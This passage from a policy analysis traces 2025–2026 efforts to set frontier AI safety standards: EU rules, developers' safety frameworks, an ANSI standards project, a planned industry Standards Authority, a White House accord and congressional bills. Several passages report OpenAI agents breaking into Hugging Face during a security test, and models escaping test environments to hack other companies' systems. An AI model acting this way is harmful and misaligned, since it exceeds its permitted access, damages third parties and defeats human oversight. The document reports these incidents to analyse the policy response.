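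The AI Act mainly regulates models that a company places on the market. It excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research, and it generally does not apply to research and testing before release. The Act's preamble says that the duties for general-purpose models should not apply to purely internal uses, unless these are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. It is unclear whether this exemption covers a model that writes most of the code for a company's products.

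Under the code of practice, a company that releases a model must also assess its risks during development. A model that the company never releases may fall entirely outside the European rules. SB 53 therefore comes closer than the AI Act to creating legal demand for the kind of standard that Cihon had in mind, though it regulates the risks from a company's models, not research as such.

### Separating pressure from difficulty

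| Text | Main pressure | Sponsor | Start | Time to a usable text | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model Context Protocol** | None from outside the industry | Anthropic | Released November 2024 | Usable at release | Over 10,000 public servers after a year |
| **Agent2Agent** | None from outside the industry | Google | Released April 2025 | Usable at release | More than 50 supporting companies at launch |
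| **ISO/IEC 42001** | Customers | SC 42 | Around 2020 | Three to four years | Includes Anthropic and Infosys; total unknown |
| **EN 18286** | AI Act | European Commission, through CEN and CENELEC | Requested May 2023 | Almost three and a half years | Too early to tell |
| **EU code of practice** | AI Act | European Commission | September 2024 | A little over nine months | Most leading Western developers, but not Meta |

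The table does not show that standards appear faster when nobody outside the industry asks for them. A protocol is easier to agree on than a standard for preventing harm, and engineers can see at once whether two programs connect. Anthropic and Google also wrote their first drafts in private, so the table leaves out that time, and neither company had to satisfy hundreds of experts from different countries.

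The ten requested European topics are more informative, because they face the same legal pressure but differ in difficulty. In November 2025 the draft on quality management was already out for public enquiry, while JTC 21 was still waiting for working drafts on bias and dataset quality. Committees have written about quality management for decades, but experts still disagree about what counts as unfair bias. This supports the idea that standards depend on settled knowledge, even when a law demands them.

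The code of practice, however, indicates that part of the European delay comes from the rules for writing a formal standard. Systemic risk from frontier models is a newer and less settled subject than quality management, but the experts finished the code in less than a quarter of the time that EN 18286 took. They could decide on the wording after hearing comments, without winning a vote of national bodies. Because they worked quickly, the Commission later had to publish an explanation of how to interpret part of the code.

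The table contains no common standard that limits harm to outsiders and was written by companies without outside pressure. The developers' own safety frameworks come closest. Anthropic published one in September 2023, before any law required it, although governments were already discussing regulation. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks. But each company chooses its own thresholds and can change them without asking the others.

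## The 2026 record on frontier AI safety standards

In 2019, Cihon forecast that a standard for safe AI research would take a concerted effort. By December 2026, efforts included an American standards project, a plan for a new standards body, an accord between six companies and the White House, and three bills in Congress. Much of this work builds on the safety frameworks that developers began writing for themselves in 2023.

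### Frameworks before and after Seoul

The first frameworks appeared in late 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded and that Amazon and Meta later joined. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, and METR, a research organisation, published an introduction to the idea. Anthropic and OpenAI acted before governments had secured a formal promise from companies. More than a dozen other companies followed after signing the Seoul commitments of May 2024.

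Once tests show that a model has reached one of a framework's capability thresholds, the developer decides whether its safeguards are good enough to release the model or train it further. If they are not, the developer should pause.

Developers disagree about which baseline to measure risk against. Suppose they agree that no release may increase the number of people able to mount a serious cyberattack by more than 10 percent. If 1,000 people can do so today and the baseline is fixed, the limit stays at 1,100. If each developer instead compares its model with those already available, the first release can raise the number to 1,100, the second to 1,210 and the fifth to about 1,610, with each release staying within the limit. The Forum calls this "risk creep". But a developer that uses the fixed baseline may have to hold back a model while less careful rivals release theirs.

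The problem of the three labs arises here too, and it gives developers their own reason to want a common standard. The Forum says a harmonised approach across the industry may help with the question. It also argues that governments generally recognise these dangers, whereas views of other AI risks can vary with culture. If so, extreme risks should cause fewer disputes over values in an international committee than fairness does. The technical side is harder, because most estimates of these risks are still qualitative.

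The Frontier Model Forum's work shows a similar mix of initiative and response. Its *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* page lists seven publications from October 2023 to June 2025. The first explained red teaming. The other six, including those on thresholds and capability tests, came out after the members had made commitments at Seoul.

### A request to send the work to SC 42

In September 2025 the Frontier Model Forum (2025) wrote to NIST, the American standards agency, which was outlining a standard on how to test AI. The Forum asked for separate guidance on the most advanced general-purpose models. It wanted the guidance to extend existing ISO/IEC standards and recommended feeding the draft into SC 42.

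The letter also explained why such a standard would be difficult to write. A program that detects pneumonia in X-rays takes one kind of image and gives one kind of answer, so a committee can specify what to test. A general-purpose model accepts almost any request, and its developer cannot list all its capabilities and risks in advance. This point is more believable coming from the Forum, which was asking for a standard, than from a company that opposed one.

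The letter matters for the timing because in it the largest developers' own association asked for international standards ten months before the break-in at Hugging Face. The association had some prompting, since NIST was already working on a draft and the EU's rules for general-purpose models had taken effect the month before the letter.

### INCITS 594202x

The American project began publicly on 16 June 2026 with ANSI's invitation to take part, *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). The planned standard, INCITS 594202x, is a framework for managing the unique risks that frontier AI poses to public safety and security, including the creation of advanced cyber or biological threats.

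The Frontier Model Forum is the project's most visible backer. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, endorsed the project in the announcement and was due to lead a session on it at ANSI's summit in July, with experts from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. Rohit Israni, who chairs INCITS's AI committee, also spoke in favour of the project. Anyone from industry, government, universities or civil society can ask to contribute.

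Federal policymakers had become much more interested in frontier AI in the weeks before the announcement. In early June, President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called this a pivot, since less than three months earlier the White House had advised Congress against new federal rule-making on AI. Days after the order, Roll Call (2026) reported that members of both parties had released a 269-page draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years and, according to IAPP, allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

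Lori Trahan, one of the House draft AI bill's two lead authors, wrote that the announcement of what Anthropic's Mythos model could do in cybersecurity had moved her to support it, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House remained sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

ANSI's announcement came 12 days after the draft bill, too soon for the bill to have caused the project, and the Forum had asked for something similar the previous September. But the bill could have made the project more useful. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists "frontier AI framework" and "independent verification organization" among the terms the bill defines. If Congress required frameworks and outside checks, a standard on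 what a good framework contains would be useful immediately. California's SB 53 already creates a weaker incentive to develop such a standard.

The project still appears to be at an early stage. The announcement described it as new work and gave no date for a draft, and the "202x" in its number is a placeholder for the year of publication.

The announcement did not mention SC 42 either, but the standard has a clear path to it. The people who write the standard could also help ANSI promote it there, since INCITS's AI committee prepares the American position. ANSI could use the text as the draft for an ordinary proposal or submit the published standard for adoption. Either way, it would need 33 votes if all 49 of SC 42's voting members voted yes or no. Adoption is quicker, but other countries may be reluctant to accept an American text that they could hardly change.

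It is less certain whether the standard will cover research before release. ANSI refers to the "full risk management lifecycle", and the companies' existing frameworks include thresholds for further training as well as for release. A standard based on these frameworks would apply inside the laboratory, at least to the decision to continue training a dangerous model, but it might not cover how the laboratory supervises its experiments. The Forum's 2025 report lists the full automation of AI research among the dangers that frameworks may address, but ANSI's announcement names only cyber and biological threats as examples.

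### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. Hugging Face was neither the agents' developer nor a customer in the test, and companies have the least reason to write standards against harm to such third parties.

That month Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He thought industry should provide most of the money, because the organisation would need highly skilled staff and a lot of computing power. The Straits Times (2026) reports, in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, that the three companies then began to work together on the idea, and that OpenAI confirmed this on 15 September.

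The confirmation came shortly after a researcher, Jacob Coxon, left Anthropic with a warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Bilal Chughtai, a former Google DeepMind researcher, publicly agreed with him. The same week, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him, but Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes".

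### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 24 September, the technology news site *The Information* reported that the three companies intended to call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and to start it without government oversight (*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, 2026).

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have modeled their planned Standards Authority on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects them and punishes violations. FINRA is a private body, but nearly every brokerage that deals with the public has to join it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. A brokerage that FINRA expels loses most of its business, while a laboratory that left the Standards Authority would lose only what customers, insurers or officials chose to withhold from it.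 Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the plan's enforcement powers are still undefined.

The companies had first wanted a body with federal oversight. The White House drafted an order to create a public-private regulator, but the order stalled. Stan reports that it lacked support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of the story in *The Information*, attributes the failure to open opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Both explanations may be right. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it became more involved.

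According to 李, the Standards Authority would have four main tasks:

- supporting tests by outsiders before a model's release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- specifying how laboratories should carry out their earlier voluntary promises
- certifying independent auditors

The working group had not decided whether the body should also test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, but some members of the group doubted that it had enough resources. The group also had not settled who would fill which roles. The candidates for scientific adviser included METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. The group had not yet approached everyone on its lists.

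Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs rules but objected to the largest companies setting them. The first evaluations would probably leave out Meta and many open-source developers, which partly answers his objection because these rivals would not have to pay for tests at first. But the Standards Authority would also decide which models need evaluation, so a smaller company might have no say in the rules now and still have to follow them later, when its models become more capable.

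Other critics think an industry cannot police itself. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised it. The companies can reply that they first asked for federal oversight and the White House told them to agree among themselves. That is a fair defence of their motives, but it does not give the Standards Authority any power over a member that breaks the rules.

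A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum raised a different doubt, that companies and politicians sometimes create new institutions in response to public worry without solving the underlying problem. The Forum has existed since 2023 and already works on safety standards. The new body would differ from it mainly by certifying auditors and perhaps running tests. It is hard to judge how much this would matter until the founders settle the new body's powers.

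The companies hoped to launch the Standards Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. By early December, there was no public sign that they had.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump hosted the heads of the largest AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

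The companies promised controls to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended. Oversight staff would have enough authority to keep models from hacking into other systems. Outsiders would assess the controls, and an independent committee of each company's board would review progress. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the accord has no means of enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing".

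The promise about hacking is good evidence that the break-in influenced the accord. It describes almost exactly what went wrong in July, whereas the Forum's 2025 report, though it also covers autonomous behaviour, puts more emphasis on people misusing models to attack others. Duball also says the break-in set off the latest push for safety.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the accord as a path towards self-regulation but thought it left questions unanswered. Zuckerberg called it a start. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

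The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force in early December. The White House then published the dates below, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists. (SpaceX appears there in place of xAI.)

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| **31 December 2026** | Appoint an outside auditor, set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models, and publish a dated plan for technical controls |
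| **31 January 2027** | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls, and try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance |

Under their voluntary pledges, the companies have to hire auditors a month before they need to have standards for the auditors to check. The standards will be internal, so six companies could adopt six different ones and all meet the deadline. A common standard such as INCITS 594202x would let auditors compare the companies, but it will not be ready in time. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

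### Standards for AI that improves itself

Much of this work concerns the models laboratories produce. Some recent proposals concern the research itself, as AI does more of it. A model improves itself in this sense if it does the research that leads to its successor, which may then do the next round faster.

Suppose the first generation of models takes 12 months to develop and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. Five generations would then take a little over 23 months, and the fifth would take about three weeks. Nobody knows whether progress would speed up like this, but if it did, people would have very little time to test the later models. A rule that each generation must take at least six months would stretch the total to 36 months.

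OpenAI asked Washington in September to lead a global effort on standards for AI systems that improve themselves. Altman told the United Nations Security Council on 23 September that OpenAI would slow down, and he called for national and international standards for frontier AI. In early December he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future".

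OpenAI's request is the closest any leading developer has come to asking for the standard that Cihon thought unlikely, but OpenAI asked the government to lead. A company willing to slow down if its competitors do has good reason to want someone with power over all of them. The request therefore suggests real concern about the risk and little confidence that companies could handle it by agreement.

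The draft SAFE AI Act would go further. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed within about two weeks. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), CAISI could require companies to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing frontier models. It could also require a specified level of "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

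The bill is one of three that Hashim and colleagues consider serious. All three would give a new regulator in the Commerce Department a role in evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who tests the models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| **SAFE AI Act** (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards before internal or external use |
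| **MONITOR Act** (Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before each release |
| **FRONTIER Act** (Trahan, revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would cover models that a company uses only for its own research, which the European rules do not. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, as in the Hugging Face case. If it became law, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

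*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office, gives the sponsors' reasons for the bill. Jacobs says that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Beyer also cites recent incidents and warnings from experts. The bill's chances were uncertain because it had only one Republican sponsor in early December and Trump had opposed federal legislation in September.

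### Concern or pressure

Defenders of the developers can point out that the companies started early. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks by the end of 2023. In June 2025 the Forum described the automation of AI research as a possible extreme risk, and three months later it asked for an international standard. These steps came before the break-in and the bills of 2026, so neither can explain them.

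The companies reacted differently to the same events, which is evidence against explaining their behavior by pressure alone. Zuckerberg and Huang opposed the White House order, while Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted a regulator. Those three companies also continued with their plan after the order had stalled, when Congress was deadlocked and the President was dismissing the risks. A company that only wanted to head off a law would have had little reason to hurry then.

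The companies may also have differed for reasons other than concern. Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use, so it could lose sales if development slowed. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may find tests and audits easier to afford than their smaller rivals would. The three laboratories also faced other pressures, including a congressional election in November and the risk of lawsuits. OpenAI already faced a class action over the break-in, and Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

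The best evidence that pressure matters comes from inside OpenAI. *The New York Times*, as summarised by Duball, reported that the company ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the break-in. Concern and at least some of the knowledge were already there, but they were not enough to change what the company did. Common commitments on audits came only after the incident, and dates for them only after a meeting with government officials.

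Anthropic's behaviour in October is harder to interpret. *Politico* published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to members of Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could forestall stronger rules. The draft might even have made it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Outside criticism changed the company's position. Within days it said that it would revise the draft, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthropic may have written the original draft to protect its business, or it may have written what it thought Congress would pass.

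The resignations fit partly under both headings. A researcher who objects from inside a laboratory would have to follow a safety standard, so the objection is internal pressure. Once the researcher resigns and talks to the press, the objection adds to the public pressure on the company. Amodei called for a slowdown within days of Coxon's departure, but he could have held that view for years.

On the evidence so far, the developers' own concern explains much of what the proposals contain, but pressure better explains when companies agreed to act together. Some documents and later events could show whether this is right.

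| Evidence | Would favour concern | Would favour pressure |
|---|---|---|
| **First internal drafts of the plan for a Standards Authority** | They date from before the break-in | They date from after it |
| **The original proposal for INCITS 594202x** | It argues from the developers' own need for common methods | It argues from expected laws or customers' demands |
| **The audits in 2027** | Companies continue them even if the bills fail | Companies cut them back once Congress loses interest |
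| **Rules for internal research** | Companies accept common limits before a law requires them | Companies accept limits only when a law is close |

Hassabis made his proposal in the same month as the break-in, so it could help with the first test. If he wrote it before he knew of the break-in, the idea for the Standards Authority cannot have come from the break-in, although the break-in may still have helped him find partners.

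### Why the new work began outside ISO and IEEE

ISO and IEC would have been too slow for the events of 2026. If a national body had put a proposal to the vote on 1 August, soon after the break-in, the 12-week ballot would have closed on 24 October, nearly four weeks after the accord. The committee would then have had until October 2029, or 2030 with an extension, to bring a full standard to the approval stage.

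Control is probably another reason. Three companies can decide among themselves what the Standards Authority will do, but at SC 42 they would have to act through national bodies and persuade dozens of countries, including some whose own companies compete with them. Effective tests for dangerous capabilities may also contain information that neither the laboratories nor the American government wants to share widely.

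Neither reason fully explains why the laboratories did not go to IEEE, where a small group can start a project without the support of any country. They may have wanted the backing of the White House, or at least its approval. IEEE could have given them a published standard, but it has no special influence over American policy.

The state of the science also affects which topics standards bodies take up. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined OpenAI's published plan for federal rules and found that its most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, relied on methods that did not exist yet. A new body can revise its tests every few months while researchers work on better ones, but a formal standard cannot change that quickly.

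INCITS 594202x is a partial exception, since INCITS belongs to the formal system and works by consensus. It covers a framework for managing risk, which is more settled than the tests. Roberts and Ziosi recommended a similar division, in which formal bodies handle the process and newer institutions supply the tests.

Governments and charities have also found it easier to bring companies together than to start a formal project. In December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the signatories of the Dumfries House Principles, ten voluntary principles for responsible AI development. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that negotiations began about two months earlier, after King Charles III invited the participants to a meeting in Scotland. The negotiations took less time than a single ballot at ISO. The Ditchley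 Foundation, a non-profit that holds conferences on British and American relations, drafted the text.
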